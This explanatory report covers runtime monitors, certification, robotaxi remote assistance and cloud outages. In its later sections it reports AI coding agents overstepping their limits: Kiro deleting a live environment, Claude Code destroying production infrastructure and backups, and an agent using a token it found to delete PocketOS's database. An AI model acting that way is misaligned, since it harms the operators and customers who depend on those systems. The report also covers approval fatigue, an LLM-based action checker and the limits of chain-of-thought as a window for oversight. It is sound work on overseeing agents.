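The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the higher figure may include a later save. According to the laboratory, flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The save counts can't confirm the 98 percent figure because they leave out crashes the system failed to prevent. But they are more informative than a supplier's efficiency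 figure, because the system records every recovery and investigators can check how close the aircraft came to the ground. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) reports that it will eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft.

Auto GCAS responds to a dive in the same way whatever the cause, including a distracted pilot, so the same design can protect against a neural network's mistakes.

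### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Auto GCAS checks where the aircraft is heading. Other runtime monitors look for inputs that a learned controller's training did not cover.

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to record the range of each measurement during training and flag anything outside it. This misses unusual combinations. Suppose a controller for a cooling-water tank was trained on records in which the plant needed a lot of water on hot days and little on cold ones. If the plant needs a lot of water on a cold day, the temperature and the demand are both in their usual ranges, so neither is flagged. A better monitor measures how far this pair of values is from the nearest pairs in the training data and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold. Disagreement between several networks, which Google's engineers used as a safety margin for cooling, can also indicate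 an unfamiliar situation.

Every such monitor misses some problems and raises some false alarms, and raising its threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. For example, a low threshold might flag 9 of 10 unfamiliar situations but also 50 of 1,000 ordinary ones. A higher threshold might reduce the false alarms to 5 but flag only 6 of the 10 unfamiliar situations.

The right balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on the consequences of each. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS, where false alarms must be very rare, with lift doors, which should almost never miss a person standing in the way. If the doors reopen for no reason, people can take the stairs. For a learned controller, the effect of a false alarm depends on the fallback. At a data centre, the conventional rules take over and use a little more energy, but if the fallback is an operator, false alarms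 take up their attention and reduce their trust.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar situations can flag harmless ones and miss dangerous ones that look familiar. For example, if a controller's only inputs are the water level, the plant's demand and the price of electricity, the monitor may flag nothing while the tank leaks.

So a monitor for unfamiliar inputs cannot replace a check of the recoverable set. It can still warn before the system gets close to a limit. It can also be used where nobody knows how to calculate the recoverable set, but in that case it offers no guarantee.

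### Aviation rules and the runtime-assurance standard

Aviation regulators normally expect engineers to trace software back to written requirements and test it against them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this doesn't work well for neural networks. For instance, testers measure how much of a program their tests exercise. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100 percent while revealing very little.

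The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to provide evidence about the training data, the learning process and the finished model. It will initially reject learned components at assurance levels A and B, the two highest, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also limits early approvals to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and requires training to finish before the model enters service. A controller that uses reinforcement learning, like the one at Yokkaichi, would not qualify.

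EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by their relationship with their users. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it works with little or no human intervention in real time. A general set of rules for levels 1 and 2 is furthest along. Those rules leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's latest guidance paper, released for comment in June 2026, addresses reinforcement learning and level 3.

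| Document | State in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) | Published in November 2025. The comment period has closed, and EASA has yet to publish its replies. |
| EASA's second proposal, for particular areas of aviation | Still to come |
| EASA's guidance paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ASTM F3269-21, on runtime assurance | Active since November 2021 |

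Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA is moving towards requirements for these areas. European and American standards bodies are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, its first edition was due in mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D, because the working group had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

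The FAA in the United States has started with individual applications. One is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to use it. The company chose a function at level D so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to require with little risk to flights.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, takes the Simplex approach. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for drones. Under the standard, developers can use runtime assurance instead of the usual evidence about how they designed a complex function. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. Developers can then improve the complex function after certification with less need for a new approval. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot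 based on machine learning.

F3269 also allows a human to be the backup. The tank example shows how large a drawback this can be, since the monitor has to act early enough to allow for the slowest acceptable human response.

EASA wants evidence about the learned component itself, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say that being part of a larger system does not reduce the evidence required for that component. ASTM's F3269 instead puts most of the burden of proof on the equipment around the component.

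### Where the backup argument fails

If the monitor and the backup are sound, no one has to understand the learned controller to keep the tank from overflowing. Closing the valve is always safe, the recoverable set takes one line of arithmetic, and the level gauge measures the hazard directly. Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious about the general case. They say that runtime assurance should add to people's confidence in the primary controller, and that developers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

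Some systems have no safe backup. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, and circling is safe only while the fuel lasts. Auto GCAS has no safe manoeuvre when the aircraft is too slow, so it can only inform the pilot. At Yokkaichi, the only fallback for the two valves was apparently an operator. Backups can also conflict. A drone that climbs to avoid the ground might enter airspace it must stay out of. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and accepts that it may cross the other boundary.

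In other systems a safe backup exists, but nobody can calculate when it will still work. One method divides the possible states into a grid and checks each point. Two aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude need eight numbers to describe their positions and velocities. With 100 steps for each number, the grid has 100⁸ points, or 10 million billion. Engineers can instead use a smaller set of states that they can prove safe, but the backup will then interrupt the learned controller more often than necessary. Simulating the recovery during operation avoids the grid, but the guarantee no longer holds if the real system deviates too far from the model used in the simulation.

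The limits may still not cover the real hazard. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most existing vehicle monitors check for immediate dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. A vehicle could pass all these checks and still take a route that leaves it without enough energy to finish its trip. The paper proposes checking whether the mission remains achievable after each high-level command, given its checkpoints, restricted areas and remaining budget.

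The tank's monitor has the same weakness. It prevents an overflow, but the learned controller could still let the tank run dry or wear out the valve by moving it constantly. Engineers can add limits for both, and a tank may need so few limits that they can list them all, which was hard to do for Luo and colleagues' chiller plants. If they miss one, the monitor will not switch to the backup to prevent the harm that limit would have covered, however well they have verified the backup. Somebody then has to know enough about the controller to predict the harm, or notice it in the results while there is still time to act.

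## Robotaxi fleets and their remote staff

Unlike an aeroplane, a driverless taxi can usually stop and wait for help. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies on this when its driving software cannot choose an action with confidence. The car sends a question to a remote worker, the worker answers, and the software carries on driving.

### Questions, answers and suggested paths

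Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of traffic cones. The car sends a remote worker a question about which lane the cones close. The worker looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. In harder cases the worker can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it. On a narrow, blocked street, for example, the worker might guide the car into a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, so that a truck can get past.

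The software controls the steering and brakes throughout. It can delay or reject a proposed path, for example if a cyclist is about to cross it. It also keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of these situations without assistance.

Waymo's software decides when to involve a person, whereas a refinery operator watches the plant and decides when to step in. The remote staff do not watch any car continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Each worker answers a request, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next one, which may come from a different car. This arrangement saves a lot of labour, but if the software makes a mistake with high confidence, the remote staff are unlikely to notice in time.

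In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The 70 included a US team that handled collisions and talked to the police.

### Advice compared with remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link, so delays matter. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. With a 250-millisecond delay each way, a car going 30 miles an hour would travel 3.4 metres before its video reached a remote driver, and another 3.4 metres before the driver's command reached the car, not counting reaction time.

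*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on answers from seven US companies. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote advice. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck would pull safely off the freeway if nobody answered its request.

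Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control of a car moving at 2 miles an hour or less and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, so they don't have to wait for someone to come and move it. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the company said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

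A quarter-second delay matters much less when a stationary car requests help with some cones, where wrong advice is a bigger problem. All seven companies said that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car's sensors can show whether a proposed path is clear of cyclists, but they are less useful for checking advice that the software requested because it could not interpret the scene.

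Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that people who only advise a car can still be driving it, because a single input can be enough to make someone a driver. He suggests that when a Waymo car asks for help, it may drop for some tens of seconds from level 4 on the industry's automation scale, where the car drives itself, to level 2, where a person has to supervise it. If he is right, the adviser needs to know enough about the scene to take that responsibility, and a few seconds may not be enough to learn it.

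### The power cut of 20 December 2025

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the early days of the service, when the fleet was much smaller.

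The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission (2026) with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems for several hours, according to the company. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
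| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers start calling its hotline for emergency services. |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers take longer. |
| 17:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car that is blocking a street near a fire. Ten minutes later the dispatcher is still on hold. |
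| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of incidents than at any other time that day. |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But cars waiting for confirmation stayed where they were, sometimes at intersections. Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes these as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, which averaged nearly two per car. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, including some where it had parked out of the way.

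San Francisco counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles. The city believes these counts are too low because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had records of at least four.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00 and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers could have told Waymo which cars to move first, but they were also stuck in a queue. In a similar but smaller incident in June 2025, five calls over 38 minutes got no effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

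Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him. Firefighters had to move a car more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, and dispatchers were on the phone to Waymo two hours before it. But once the surge began, Waymo suspended the service in less than an hour. The suspension stopped new rides, but cars already on the road still had to cross dark intersections or find somewhere to park.

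### How many cars one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots call the number of machines one person can supervise "fan-out". A simple estimate is

fan-out = (time a machine can run alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

The extra one is the machine the person is helping while the others run alone.

Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. A car runs alone for 59.5 minutes between answers, so the fan-out (cars per person) is 59.5 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 120, and the fleet keeps 1,000 ÷ 120, or about 8.3, people busy. If the cars request help six times as often, each runs alone for only 9.5 minutes between answers. The fan-out drops to 20, and the fleet keeps 50 people busy.

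A company needs more than 8.3 people on an ordinary day because requests bunch up by chance. If the cars ask independently, the number of people needed at any moment has a standard deviation of about 2.9, the square root of 8.3. With 17 people on duty, more than 99 percent of requests would get an answer at once. A manager who looked at months of records from ordinary days could reasonably conclude that 17 was more than enough.

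In a power cut, dark traffic signals make many cars request help at once, so the requests are no longer independent. Seventeen people can answer 34 requests a minute, but the fleet can generate up to 100. Within about half an hour, some 660 of the 1,000 cars would be waiting at any moment, for an average of 19 minutes each. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that waiting cars don't get in each other's way and that a chaotic intersection takes no longer to assess than a few traffic cones.

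A larger fleet makes the problem worse if the company sets its staffing from averages.

| | 1,000 cars | 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| People busy on an average day | 8.3 | 33 |
| People on duty, allowing for chance | 17 | 51 |
| People needed if requests rise sixfold | 50 | 200 |

Chance variations partly cancel out in a large fleet, so the company needs fewer spare staff per car. That leaves it with a quarter of the staff it needs in the surge, instead of a third.

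In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it bases staffing on projections by city, time of day, trips and mileage. It expects requests per mile to keep falling and staffing to change accordingly. But if the software improves mainly on ordinary streets, Waymo will need fewer people on an average day and so have fewer available for an emergency. The same reasoning applies to engineers who approve requests from software agents.

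Waymo's actual staffing is hard to check this way. At 30 seconds per request, 70 people could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or about ten for each of the 829 cars in the affected area. But 70 is the figure for February, and those people serve every city. Waymo has not published how long an answer takes, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help.

Some requests also take far longer than 30 seconds. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, puts the average time to clear a robotaxi stoppage at about 20 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. If each stoppage occupied a remote worker throughout, ten stoppages an hour would add another 3.3 people to the 8.3.

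### Changes since the power cut

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces confirmation requests. One decision about a district can replace hundreds about individual intersections. The company has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. They declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when capacity would increase.

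Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it brings in more people, moves work to another centre or makes fewer cars available. This ties fleet size to the number of staff available to help, but Zoox has to make these changes early because cars already on the road may still need help.

Cummings told Reuters that she wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). More staff would shorten the queue but might not clear the traffic. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have to free particular cars first. A worker who takes the next request from a pool sees one car at a time and may not know which one is holding up the rest.

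Remote staff also have limited control over individual cars. In August 2025, a Waymo car got stuck in slow traffic near a roadside fire on a freeway in Redwood City. Remote assistance did not solve the problem, and a highway patrol officer drove the car away about 30 minutes after the call, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). In March 2026, a local police officer had to drive a Waymo car out of the way during the response to a shooting, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports.

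On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks show. Some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's incident register entry, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars blocking traffic for hours. Waymo said congestion had disrupted normal operations.

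The July jam did not test the blackout marker, because dark signals did not cause it. It did show that another shared cause could immobilise many cars at once, and remote workers cannot recharge a car's battery. Waymo could have foreseen the crowd, if not its exact effects, and kept cars away or sent them home with enough charge. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco now keeps robotaxis away from large events with geofences, virtual boundaries that the cars must stay outside. The fleet has grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities.

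### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did much more harm by moving after a crash than the stationary cars did in the power cut. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

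Remote staff lacked the causal power to prevent this, because the car started moving again almost at once. At first they also lacked the epistemic access to know what it had done, because the 14-second video it sent them a few minutes later showed the collision but ended before the dragging.

Faster communication would not necessarily have helped. Waymo says its cars alert remote staff to a collision in about 100 milliseconds, but are designed to pull over whether or not a person confirms. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but if a person may be under the car, it has to stay still until somebody has looked. The software therefore needs a way to recognise that possibility or a rule that keeps the car stationary when the situation is unclear.

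By the next morning, Cruise employees had a longer video that showed the dragging, and they met regulators that day. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate later found that the employees had tried to play the full video, with connection problems in some meetings, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report with the federal road safety regulator, leaving out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors ended the robotaxi business the next month.

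Regulators oversee robotaxis after the fact and depend on the companies for much of the evidence. After the power cut, Waymo at first claimed that its data on stopped cars were confidential. It released the totals three weeks later but maintained that claim for its regular reports. San Francisco therefore still doesn't know how long each stop lasted or where it happened, information it needs to plan routes for ambulances and fire engines in the next emergency.

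## Cloud computing: automated repair and AI agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, so a fault in its data centres can stop many unrelated businesses at once. Programs do most of the routine work there, such as moving traffic away from broken machines. More recently, engineers have let AI agents change live systems. These agents use a language model to choose commands and then run them.

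### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage that began in northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025 came from conventional code. It started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. A program reaches DynamoDB by looking up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can respond.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that keep these records up to date. The DNS Planner checks which machines are healthy and regularly writes a new plan of addresses. Three DNS Enactors, each in a separate zone of the region, pick up the latest plan and copy it into the records. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than the one it applied.

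Suppose Enactor A has plan 100 and Enactor B later picks up plan 140.

1. A confirms that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use and starts copying it, but runs into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produces many newer plans, and B quickly copies plan 140 into all the records.
3. A reaches DynamoDB's main record and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Its check is now out of date.
4. B deletes plan 100 because it is so old, although it is now in use. The record is left without any addresses.

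The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying another plan, so the system could not repair itself. Having three Enactors protects against the failure of one, but they all ran the same faulty procedure. A check at the moment of writing would have stopped A, and a rule against deleting the plan in use would have stopped B.

### Fourteen hours of recovery

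| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | The record becomes empty. New connections to DynamoDB fail immediately. |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify the DNS records as the cause. |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools the engineers need. |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records. |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the programs that manage physical servers. |
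| 05:28 | Those programs have regained contact with all the servers. |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off a safety mechanism that is removing healthy equipment. |
| 10:36 | New virtual servers start and connect normally again. |
| 14:20 | The outage ends, apart from some delayed repairs. |

Engineers needed 50 minutes to find the cause and 2 hours 37 minutes to restore the records. They spent most of the other 12 hours on problems that the first failure had caused in other automated systems.

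The programs that manage physical servers must use DynamoDB to renew a "lease" on each one every few minutes, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the programs tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. As with the robotaxis' requests for help during the power cut, work arrived faster than it could be handled. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work.

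Next, a backlog delayed the network settings of new virtual servers. Some servers went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed health checks and then passed them again. In response, the safety mechanism removed working equipment. AWS detected this at 6:52, but engineers did not switch the mechanism off until 9:36.

Customers couldn't report problems through the support website until 2:40 either. The website had moved to another region as planned, but an account-data system sent it invalid data that locked legitimate users out. The website could bypass that system only if it failed to respond. MCAS on the 737 MAX was similarly vulnerable to invalid data.

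Nobody could have intervened between the deletion and the failure. Human oversight consisted of diagnosis and repair, and the engineers first had to repair some of their own tools. Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also planned to test recovery procedures at scale and to limit how much equipment a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove from service when health checks fail. That limit should reduce the damage from false readings, whatever their cause.

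### The Kiro incident

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had played a part in at least two AWS outages. In mid-December 2025, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a customer-facing system. The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, which carries a Reuters summary, says the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that the Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter.

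Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon called the claim of a second outage entirely false.

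The accounts differ less than the dispute suggests. In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change or say how long "brief" was. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Both sides also agree that AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the incident.

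Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, as Amazon says, but the permissions don't explain why the agent chose to make the change by deleting the environment. An engineer with the same access might well have looked for a less drastic way to make it.

### Two deleted databases

The engineer Grigorev describes a similar mistake in more detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to move a website to AWS when the agent deleted the live systems behind another site, the course platform DataTalks.Club. The agent had advised against putting both sites on shared infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but Grigorev did not think a separate setup was worth the trouble.

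The agent used Terraform, a program that compares a written description of the infrastructure with its record of what exists, then creates or deletes resources to make them match. Fortune (2026) reports that a mistake in setting up a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what it could safely delete. The agent tried to remove duplicates but deleted the network, the services and a database with years of course records. The recovery snapshots were deleted too, though Grigorev later got the database back.

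Terraform has a safeguard against this. Its "plan" command lists the proposed changes, and its "apply" command carries them out. The forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) quotes Grigorev as saying that he let the agent run both commands instead of reviewing the plan himself.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across mismatched credentials. According to his account in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, the agent found an access token and used it to delete a storage volume, which the company had not realised the token allowed. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both live data and recent backups. The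 outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

### Ways to supervise an agent

Most of the available safeguards are older than AI agents. The incidents above show how several of them can fail.

| Safeguard | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's account can run only certain commands | The account has more access than anyone intended, as at AWS and PocketOS |
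| Approval | A person confirms an action before it runs | The person approves out of habit |
| Dry run | The software lists its changes without making them | Nobody reads the list, as at DataTalks.Club |
| Staged release | A change goes to a few machines first | The action cannot be done in stages |
| Rollback | Engineers restore an earlier version or a backup | The same command deletes the backups |
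| Logs | The system records every command | Someone reads them only after the damage |

Staged release works well for software updates. If an engineer sends a faulty update to 10 of 1,000 servers and it crashes them, the other 990 keep running. But the trial has to last long enough for the fault to appear. An hour's trial will miss a fault that slowly fills a server's memory and crashes it after a day. There are also actions, such as deleting a company's only database, that cannot be tried on a small part of the system first.

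Unlike permissions and separate backups, approval requires someone to pay attention when the agent acts. Developers have begun to measure how much attention people pay when approving actions.

### Why approval becomes routine

In the past, Claude Code normally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

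Reviewers can approve nearly every request without being careless, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an engineer receives 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous. If checking each one properly takes 30 seconds, the engineer spends 50 minutes a day looking for a dangerous request that appears, on average, once every 20 working days. Even a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99.9 percent of requests, and almost every check would seem like a waste of time.

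To find out whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. That decline fits with research on automation bias and boredom.

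The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at risk, so engineers may be more careful with their own live systems. But many real users have stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that automatically approves certain commands, and most of these rules let the agent run practically anything.

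People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections are surely about taste or efficiency rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. Plans arrive less often than permission requests, and they describe the purpose of the work, which is easier to judge than a single command.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing another Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent work without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent with experience. Interruptions also rise, from about 5 percent to 9 percent. These users move from approving each step to watching and intervening, which is closer to the work of a refinery operator. They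 can still intervene too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### An automatic checker in place of the person

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, uses another language model to check commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than auto mode alone.

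The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot mislead the checker into a bad decision. The checker judges whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than recognising that the action is dangerous. For example, if the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the agent might delete shared copies of the code when the user meant only the copies on one computer.

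In the earlier article, Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It missed 17 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic sells the product and ran most of these tests itself. It also found serious unintended harm in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

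Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with the results if people review few enough actions to take each one seriously. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, for example, describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and looks in when necessary, but checks each action himself when the agent's work affects other teams.

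### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

An AI system can also improve infrastructure without running it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best become starting points for further proposals. Google used an early version to find a better rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in its data centres.

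A poor assignment can strand resources. If a machine has no processor capacity left, no other job can use its spare memory. For each machine that could take a job, the new rule calculates *c*, the share of the free processor capacity that the job needs, and *m*, the share of the free memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory.

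| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B scores worst because the job would leave it with 2 cores and 56 gigabytes of memory, and few jobs need that much memory with so few cores. The two fractions in the formula penalise this imbalance. The other two terms favour machines with plenty of spare capacity, so C scores better than A.

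Google tested the rule in a simulator and on recent workloads it had not used in the search, then introduced it across its data centres. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year and, according to Google, was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

Google chose the rule over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, because the rule performed better and engineers could read it, predict its behavior and find faults in it. The rule ranks only machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad score may waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine that lacks room for it.

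*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a competing system, calls AlphaEvolve's scheduling result a "black-box" improvement. This is partly fair. Anyone can work out which machine the rule will prefer, but the formula does not show why these four terms, with equal weights, suit Google's workloads better than the alternatives. Being able to predict the rule's choices is usually enough for day-to-day supervision. An explanation of why it works would help more if the workloads changed and somebody had to decide whether the rule still suited them.

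This approach also reduces the work of supervision, because engineers can review a short rule once, whereas an agent produces new commands all day. But some tasks can't be written as one line of arithmetic, and a program of several thousand lines can be readable in principle and still contain a fault like the one in the DNS Enactors.

### What an agent's written reasoning can show

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text seems to offer the same advantage as a readable rule. An engineer or another program can check it for signs that the agent has misunderstood the task or intends to do something it shouldn't.

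Engineers can read the exact formula that the scheduler carries out. An AI model's chain of thought is less reliable, because the model's weights produce both the text and the action, and the text can leave out the reason for the action. Explanations written afterwards are even weaker evidence. Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself and published its "confession", but The Verge advised caution about details that came from the chatbot. The commands the agent ran are better evidence of what happened.

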